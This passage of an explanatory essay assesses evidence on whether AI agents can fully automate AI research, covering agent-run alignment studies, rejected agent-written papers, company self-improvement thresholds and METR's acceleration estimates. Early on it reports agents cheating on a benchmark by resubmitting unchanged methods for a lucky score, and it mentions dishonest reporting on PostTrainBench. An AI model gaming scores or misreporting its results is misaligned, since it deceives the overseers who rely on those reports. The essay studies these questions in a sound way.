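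The agents' methods were mostly variations on published ones. For sycophancy, 98% of them trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on earlier work. But a language model rated the human ideas no more novel. The agents' winning methods scored 39 for sycophancy and 42 for power seeking, and the human ideas scored 36 and 41. When the team made agents submit only methods that the language model rated as novel, the winners' scores rose to 64 and 66. In the open-ended audits, the more novel winners did much better than the original winners on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

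The team also found that agents had cheated in 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of those cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. A careful researcher repeats a measurement to find out how much of the result is due to chance.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues also report that agents outperformed human researchers on the open problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. Results on that problem can be scored, but much of alignment research offers no such score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that many alignment tasks are hard to supervise, so automated research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. Chen and colleagues raise the related problem that their agents have nothing to optimise if nobody has discovered a failure or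 built a benchmark for it.

### Two papers that the original authors rejected

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research tasks with no score to optimise in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. An agent had to write its own paper answering each question, which the original researchers then graded as conference reviewers would. Because the findings weren't public, the agent couldn't look them up or recall them.

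One question was whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing its parameters. The other was how to build an alarm that goes off when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate because the data have changed, for example if a hospital began to treat a different group of patients. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for language model fees and further credit for processors.

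The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People intervened three times, to work around a bug in the harness, to extend the deadline by a day and to ask for clearer writing. The original authors still rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personality scored 2 and the paper on the alarm scored 1.

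For the alarm, the agent tried several signals from inside the model, found none that worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". The paper also offered a different test that used only the model's predictions. On artificial data changes, this test had an AUC of 0.76 and beat two published methods, but its AUC was only 0.60 on real changes. Reviewers of the personality paper objected to its hand-picked traits, its small and poorly justified training set, and a measure that might be circular. The reviewers found both papers very hard to read.

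The agents started well, with ideas that resembled the original researchers' early approaches. But they tested these ideas in small, weak experiments and dropped them when the experiments failed. The agent working on personality had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a direction after five hours. The other agent considered six approaches and gave up on all of them within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. Both agents spent less than half of their budget for fees.

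A separate AI reviewer also criticized the agents' work over about fifteen rounds. It never recommended acceptance, and it identified many of the faults that the human reviewers later named. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of designing a better experiment. They did report their negative results honestly, unlike some agents on PostTrainBench.

A repeat of the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's harness had similar faults, although this agent found a real data set. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying ideas, which left little for a convincing test of the one it chose.

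Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the team's leading members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Nobody asked human researchers to answer the same questions in six days, so we don't know how an expert would have done in that time. But the reviewers mainly criticized the choice of data and the reasoning, which a longer deadline would not necessarily have improved.

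In both projects, the original human authors still chose the questions and explained why they mattered. For the alarm, they also described the weaknesses of existing methods and the features of the model that a good answer should use.

### Who judged The Agentic Scientist

*The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) presents a system from the company Sakana AI that covers more of the research process. A person writes a research brief, which agents can turn into a complete task, including the program that scores candidates. Other agents then propose hypotheses and test them in parallel. After choosing the best program, the system designs its own controls, removing one new component at a time, rerunning the experiment and comparing the results. Finally, it writes a paper, while a separate agent checks the claims against the data.

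According to Lange and colleagues, the system made several discoveries without human help. One is a new evolution strategy, a method that improves a solution by testing random variations and building on the better ones. It matched or beat CMA-ES, a standard method of this type, on five of seven robot control tasks that were not used to develop it. The system also improved a reinforcement learning program for language models by combining recent advances from other work.

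Programs mainly judged these autonomous discoveries. They selected the best candidate using an evaluation that people or agents had fixed in advance, and an AI reviewer then graded the papers. Outside human reviewers accepted one paper for the artificial life conference ALIFE 2026, but people had worked on it with a development version of the system and had edited and verified it, so its acceptance is evidence that the system can usefully assist researchers, not that it can do research autonomously.

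The evolution strategy is now part of evosax, a public software library, but this isn't evidence of independent interest because evosax is Lange's own project. The comparison with CMA-ES is stronger evidence because anyone can repeat it, and it shows that the method works on those tasks. Other researchers will need time to try the method before they can judge whether it is an important advance.

### Another kind of ability, or the same one over longer tasks?

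The four projects left different parts of the research to the agents.

| | Question | Metric | Method | Controls | Final judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi and colleagues | People | People | Agents | People | A fixed program |
| Chen and colleagues | People | People | Agents | Mostly people | Benchmarks and an automated audit |
| Kirgis and colleagues | People | Agents | Agents | Agents | The original authors |
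| Lange and colleagues | People, in a brief | People or agents | Agents | Agents | Programs and an AI reviewer |

People set the direction in all four studies, so none of them tests whether an agent can find a worthwhile research question. The agents succeeded most clearly when people had also chosen the metric and most of the controls, and failed most clearly when they had to supply both themselves.

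One explanation is that agents are good at improving a score but lack the judgement that research requires, such as deciding what would count as an answer or seeing that a project needs a fresh start. The two rejected papers fit this explanation well, because the agents had working code, time and money but still chose weak experiments.

The 30 runs that started from human ideas don't fit this explanation well. If agents lacked research judgement, an experienced researcher's idea should have given them an advantage, and it didn't. The benchmark may have made judgement unnecessary, because an agent that can test 150 methods doesn't need to begin with a good one. If so, a lack of judgement matters less wherever people can build a fast and reliable test.

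AI4AI-Bench also compared results at different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a language model works through a problem before it acts. The share of submissions that changed how the model being trained learns rose from 8% at the lowest level to 64% at the highest, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. The mix of models differed between levels, but the score also rose at every step among the GPT-5.6 models alone. This suggests that the agents don't wholly lack the ability, since thinking for longer shouldn't give the same model an ability it doesn't have.

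The other explanation is that research uses the same abilities as building, but each cycle of proposing, testing and revising takes longer and gives weaker feedback. An agent does well when each test takes 30 minutes and returns a number, and badly when the only feedback is a critical review of a whole paper. Practice on short tasks also seems to improve performance on other tasks. After training on GPT-5's successful attempts at the tasks in *ML-AutoResearch*, a model with 14 billion parameters improved from 0.126 to 0.420 on a separate benchmark of machine learning experiments. However, the scores varied a lot between runs and that benchmark also supplies its own metrics, so the result doesn't show that the skill extends to open questions.

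The rejected papers are the hardest result for this second explanation to account for. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours, whereas the agents in the alignment study worked productively for 48. AI reviewers had also identified the main faults in the papers, although they listed fatal problems next to trivial ones and the agents gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewer. The feedback was still clear enough to show that the papers fell short, and the agents had days left to start again.

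The second explanation accounts for more of the evidence, because it fits both the agents' success with the alignment failures and the effect of reasoning effort. It doesn't explain why an agent with time to spare would test its best idea on a tiny data set and then abandon it. The projects also differ in too many ways to show which explanation is right. The alignment study had a clear metric, but it also had five agents sharing their results, a literature survey and a purpose-built harness. Any of these might have helped with the alarm or the personality traits.

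The two explanations imply different results for newer models. If agents fail because tasks are long and feedback is weak, models that can work for longer, with better AI reviewers, should start to produce acceptable papers. If agents fail because they lack judgement, newer models should produce more thorough papers that are still bad in the same ways. Kirgis and colleagues expect that more time would have led to a longer paper with the same central faults. They gave each agent an extra day, which both used for further work, and the AI reviewer still rejected the results. This is slight evidence for their view.

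## What evidence would show full research automation

A newer model may well write papers that reviewers accept. Whether that would count as full research automation depends on the definition. The AI companies use several definitions, which differ mainly in what work they leave for people to do.

### What the companies mean

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, a goal its chief executive, Sam Altman, presented in October 2025. In *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, Harvey (2025) interprets the goal as an AI that handles entire research projects by itself. OpenAI has since described a system that works "under human supervision" to advance deep learning and alignment. The two descriptions are compatible because an AI could run every project from start to finish while people decided which projects deserved computing time and which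 models to release.

Under the strictest definition, people have no role in the research. The Indian Express describes recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human intervention. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 essay on measuring progress, likewise describes the full form as an entirely automated process with no human oversight, which the company thinks developers should avoid. A company that follows this advice will keep people in charge even if its models could do the research without them. Evidence of full automation therefore has to show that human contributions are unnecessary, whether or not people still make them.

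Other definitions come from the companies' safety frameworks, which link dangerous capabilities to stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, published in April 2025, has two levels for self-improvement. A model reaches High if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would. It reaches Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if, for several months, it lets OpenAI produce new generations of models in a fifth of the time similar progress took in 2024. At Critical, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company is rewriting the framework, so these levels may change.

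The threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) can also be reached in two ways. One is that the company's models can replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The other is that AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automated research, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

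Doubling the rate of progress here means making two years' progress in one. Suppose the computing power used in training and the efficiency of the algorithms each normally grow threefold a year, so that together they grow 9-fold. At double the rate, they would together grow 9 × 9 = 81-fold in a year. Doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily achieve this, because progress also depends on other inputs. Anthropic clarified the definition in April 2026, after readers pointed out that its earlier wording could mean doubling either the rate of progress or researchers' productivity.

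The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines a capability level for AI that could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost.

| Definition | What it leaves to people |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's automated AI researcher | Supervision |
| OpenAI's High level | Most research decisions |
| OpenAI's Critical level, by ability | Possibly priorities and release decisions |
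| OpenAI's Critical level, by speed | Any role that allows a fivefold pace |
| Anthropic's threshold, by replacement | Management and other work outside research and engineering |
| Anthropic's threshold, by speed | Any role that allows a doubled pace |
| Google DeepMind's automation level | Decisions made above the level of the research team |
| Strict recursive self-improvement | Nothing |

The definitions based on speed don't require full automation. People could still be making every important decision, only faster.

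*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an online critique, argues that the Critical level comes too late. At five times the normal speed, seven months would bring almost three years of progress before OpenAI had to act. The critique adds that OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement or "several months", and that no outside evaluator assessed self-improvement for GPT-5.5's safety documentation. It proposes stopping development when METR's 50% time horizon reaches two months. That line would also be hard to apply, because METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR counted cheating.

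### Why success at every step is not enough

Suppose a research project has eight steps: choosing a question, choosing a metric, preparing data, designing a method, writing code, training, running controls and judging the result. If an AI succeeds at each step 95% of the time, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing the whole project correctly is:

0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66

An agent could do excellently in a test of any single step and still fail at a third of its projects. To complete 95% of projects, it would need to succeed at each step about 99.4% of the time. OpenAI also warns that a failure at any part of the research process can hold back the rest.

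In practice the steps are rarely independent. If all the failures happened on the same few difficult projects, 95% of projects would succeed, but if no project had more than one failure, only 60% would. Knowing exactly how often AI succeeds at each step is therefore not enough to work out how often it completes a project.

An agent that corrects its mistakes can do much better. Let p be its chance of success on one attempt at a step, and d the chance that it notices a failure. If it can then try once more, with the same chance of success, its success rate on the step becomes:

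p + (1 − p) × d × p

| Share of failures the agent notices | Success at each step | Success over eight steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 66% |
| Half | 97.4% | 81% |
| 80% | 98.8% | 91% |
| All | 99.8% | 98% |

However, a crashed script is much easier to notice than a badly chosen question, which produces no error message. Suppose the agent notices every failure in the five technical steps but none in choosing the question, choosing the metric or judging the result. It would complete about 85% of its projects, and nearly all the remaining failures would come from those three steps.

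A second attempt also helps less if the agent repeats its mistake. In the two rejected NeurIPS papers, the main faults remained after repeated criticism. Only tests of complete projects can show how well agents correct themselves when they have to carry out every step.

### Five tests

| Test | Result in favour of full automation | Result against it |
|---|---|---|
| Novices and experts direct the same agent | Novices do almost as well as experts | Experts do clearly better |
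| AI carries out whole projects on questions it chose | Blind reviewers rate its papers as highly as human ones, and outsiders can reproduce the results | Reviewers reject most of the papers, or the results don't hold up |
| A laboratory removes human contributions | The work is as good with no people involved | The work gets worse |
| A laboratory uses AI's methods in large training runs | The methods bring the predicted gains | The gains shrink or vanish |
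| Researchers track the pace of progress | It stays faster over several generations of models, and AI is the best explanation | It falls back, or more computing power, more staff or a change in benchmarks explains it |

None of these results would settle the question alone. The first test, for example, measures whether AI can build a trained system for a given purpose, so a good result wouldn't show whether AI can choose research questions. A bad result would be stronger evidence, because an AI that still needs an expert to build a melanoma classifier can't yet do all of machine learning research.

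### Novices and experts, with and without an agent

The trial needs four groups: novices with an agent, novices without one, experts with an agent and experts without one. The organisers can randomly assign agents but not expertise, and experts may also be more persistent or more used to computers, which could affect the results. To isolate the effect of expertise, the organisers could add a group of novices and randomly give half of them an expert adviser.

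If success means that a participant's model passes a sealed test, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates in the two groups being compared. The factor 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't exist. Distinguishing a 50% success rate from a 70% one takes about 90 people per group, or 360 across all four groups, half of them experts. The organisers would need about twice as many people to detect a difference of the same size between how much the agent helps novices and how much it helps experts.

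A randomised trial reported in 2026 tested whether language models help novices with practical work in a biology laboratory. It had 153 participants and found no significant difference on its main outcome. Its design is a good model for a similar trial in machine learning because it compared real novices, with and without AI, on work they had to carry out themselves.

A trial of this size can easily miss a useful effect. With two equal groups and a 50% success rate in one, the difference would have to be at least about 22 percentage points for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Trials need more people when success is rare, and distinguishing a 5% success rate from a 10% rate takes about 430 people in each group. The organisers of a machine learning trial should therefore choose a task that a fair share of participants can complete, and score partial progress. A trial also takes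 months to run and report, so newer models may have replaced the ones it tested by then.

The same caution applies if novices and experts get similar results with an agent, because the trial may have been too small to detect a difference. If both groups really succeed 70% of the time, the organisers would need about 260 people in each group to show that novices are less than 10 percentage points behind.

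The organisers should also ask each participant whether the finished model works, before revealing its score. Wang and colleagues propose measuring how often users judge an agent's work correctly. They also cite an industry survey in which less experienced developers reported the largest productivity gains and the greatest difficulty reviewing what agents had written. A dermatologist might therefore succeed as often as an engineer but be worse at recognising her failures, and the scores alone would not show this.

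### Whole projects on questions the AI chose

For this test, the organisers would give the AI only a broad field and a budget, and it would have to find a question worth answering. Human teams would work under the same conditions. The organisers would register every project at the start, so that nobody could publish only the successes, and reviewers would receive all the papers without the authors' names. Reviewers may still recognise an AI by its style, so the organisers should check that the review was blind by asking them to guess whether an AI or a human team wrote each paper.

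An independent group would then repeat the main experiments, because a convincing paper can depend on a coding error that reviewers miss. By the formula above, distinguishing a 50% acceptance rate from a 70% one would take about 90 AI projects and 90 human projects. Kirgis and colleagues allowed $3,000 in language model fees for each paper. At that rate, the AI projects would cost about $270,000, excluding processors and reviewers, and the human projects would probably cost far more.

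Mathematics is a partial precedent. OpenAI's staff spent more than a year giving their models open problems, and after an upgrade, one model began to produce results that *Perplexity and Intelligence* describes as groundbreaking. The company thinks a similar surge in pretraining research is conceivable as soon as 2027. The mathematical results are strong evidence that AI can find answers nobody knew. But people chose the problems, and a mathematician can check a proof without running an experiment. OpenAI acknowledges that deep learning research depends more on experiments.

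### Taking people out one at a time

Epoch AI divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing ideas, building code and data sets, running experiments, analysing results and communicating them. A laboratory could remove people from one phase at a time, on otherwise similar projects, and measure the loss:

Lᵢ = S(people in every phase) − S(no people in phase i)

S is the average quality of the finished work, as judged by blind reviewers or a held-out test. The laboratory would also need projects with no people in any phase, because people in one phase can make up for the absence of people in another. For example, if people no longer plan the experiments, those who check the results may catch the mistakes that human planners would have prevented. Removing either group alone might therefore not lower S, while removing both could ruin the project. The laboratory would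 need at least eight set-ups: one with people in every phase, six with people removed from a single phase, and one with no people at all. Testing every combination would take 2⁶ = 64 set-ups.

Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Agents have probably taken over much of this work. But that team stopped after demand had fallen, and OpenAI doesn't report whether any experiments suffered, so the effect of losing this help is unknown.

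A formal test that excludes people from planning would also have to keep them from steering the project in other ways, such as through comments on the analysis. Research organisations adapt quickly to restrictions. In the week after OpenAI tightened security for its Astra model in August 2026, the processors allocated to reinforcement learning with Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but researchers shifted enough work to other models to offset about 85% of the drop.

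### Large training runs

Agents usually develop methods on small models, where an experiment takes minutes or hours. To improve a company's next model, those methods must still work in a far more expensive training run. In a fair test, the agents would predict how much a method would improve a large model. The laboratory would then train two large models with the same data and computing power, one with the new method and one without.

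Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026) raises the possibility that much of the progress in algorithms depends on methods that only work at large scale. Agents restricted to small experiments would never find these methods, even if everything they did find worked on larger models. Davidson thinks METR's failure to find any foreseeable bottleneck at Anthropic counts against this possibility. But METR is not confident in that finding, and its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

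OpenAI has published a measure that could help with such a test. It is the log-perplexity of its models before post-training, always calculated on the same held-out data. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and recent models less than 0.8, where lower is better. However, a model that learns to reason at length before answering can become much more capable without any change in this measure.

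OpenAI also reports that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models, so some of AI's ideas have evidently reached large training runs. But OpenAI hasn't published scores for matching models trained without those ideas, so outsiders can't tell how much the ideas helped.

### A lasting acceleration caused by AI

In September 2026, Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration in its own progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, shows estimates rising toward that level, from at least 1.5 times the earlier rate in the September documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 to 1.7 in the documentation for Haiku 5.5 and 1.9 from METR in November. According to Infobae, METR's figure is higher than the Haiku 5.5 figure because it includes newer, unreleased models.

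Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing states that the company "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, quotes this line and argues that METR's findings show the company has already crossed that threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and gives her own opinion. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considers it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 15 had already crossed an early warning threshold, but agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

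The estimate of 1.9 is much less certain than these disputes suggest. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the data, and is 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

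The cause is harder to establish than the speed. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't responsible, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI raised the pace from 1 to about 1.7, and other factors raised it from there to 1.9. That may be enough to meet Anthropic's threshold, which requires only that AI plausibly explain a substantial part of a doubling.

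OpenAI's perplexity scores show a much larger acceleration. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. OpenAI attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation. A large acceleration can therefore be weak evidence of how much AI contributed.

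Another question is whether the acceleration can feed itself. In a separate analysis, Cunningham and colleagues argue that the feedback loops, in which better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, are not yet strong enough to do so. A simple model shows how this fits with a doubled pace. Suppose people's own work produces one unit of progress, and each unit speeds up research enough to produce k more. The total is:

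1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k), if k is less than 1

With k = 0.5, the total is 2. AI has doubled the progress, but each round adds half as much as the one before, and all of that progress still depends on the unit that people supplied. The loop keeps going by itself only if k is at least 1, and then only until something else limits it.

Davidson breaks the loop into three links: more capable models supply more research labour, that labour increases the total research effort, and that effort produces more capable models. METR's findings made him much more confident in the first link, but only slightly more confident in the second. A doubled pace rules out the claim that a shortage of computing power for experiments would prevent any such gain, but a shortage could still slow progress later.

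*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 article on the writer Ramez Naam's website, uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks agents can complete in practice are far shorter than benchmark-based forecasts imply. This is a stronger objection to the forecasts than to METR's ratio of 1.9, because benchmarks that exaggerate ability in both periods could still give the right ratio. But the ratio would be too high if companies had recently become better at training models for the kinds of tasks in benchmarks.

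Progress could also speed up for a lasting period while people still did much of the work, as the companies' own thresholds allow. And full automation might not speed up progress much if computing power were the main limit. To link faster progress to full automation, a laboratory would have to show that the faster pace continued after it had removed people from the work.

### What outsiders cannot test

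Universities could run both the trial of novices and experts and the blind review with publicly available models. A failure would be weak evidence about the stronger models that companies use internally. The other three tests need a laboratory's staff, processors and records.

METR's work at Anthropic is the closest outsiders have come to examining this evidence, but redactions limit what anyone else can learn from it. METR was allowed to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material, so readers know where evidence is missing but can't check it. Anthropic also plans to publish an analysis of its progress, including where it stands against its threshold, but this will be a self-assessment.

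*The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026) points out that access depends on the companies' goodwill. A company can end a voluntary arrangement when the results matter most. Anthropic has promised six METR staff "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers, which Mother Jones considers far less independent than bank examination.

OpenAI supports a legal or industry requirement for companies to publicly track their progress towards self-improvement, and proposes perplexity as a shared measure. But companies train and test their models on different data, which makes the scores hard to compare. OpenAI calculated its scores on its internal codebase, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement.
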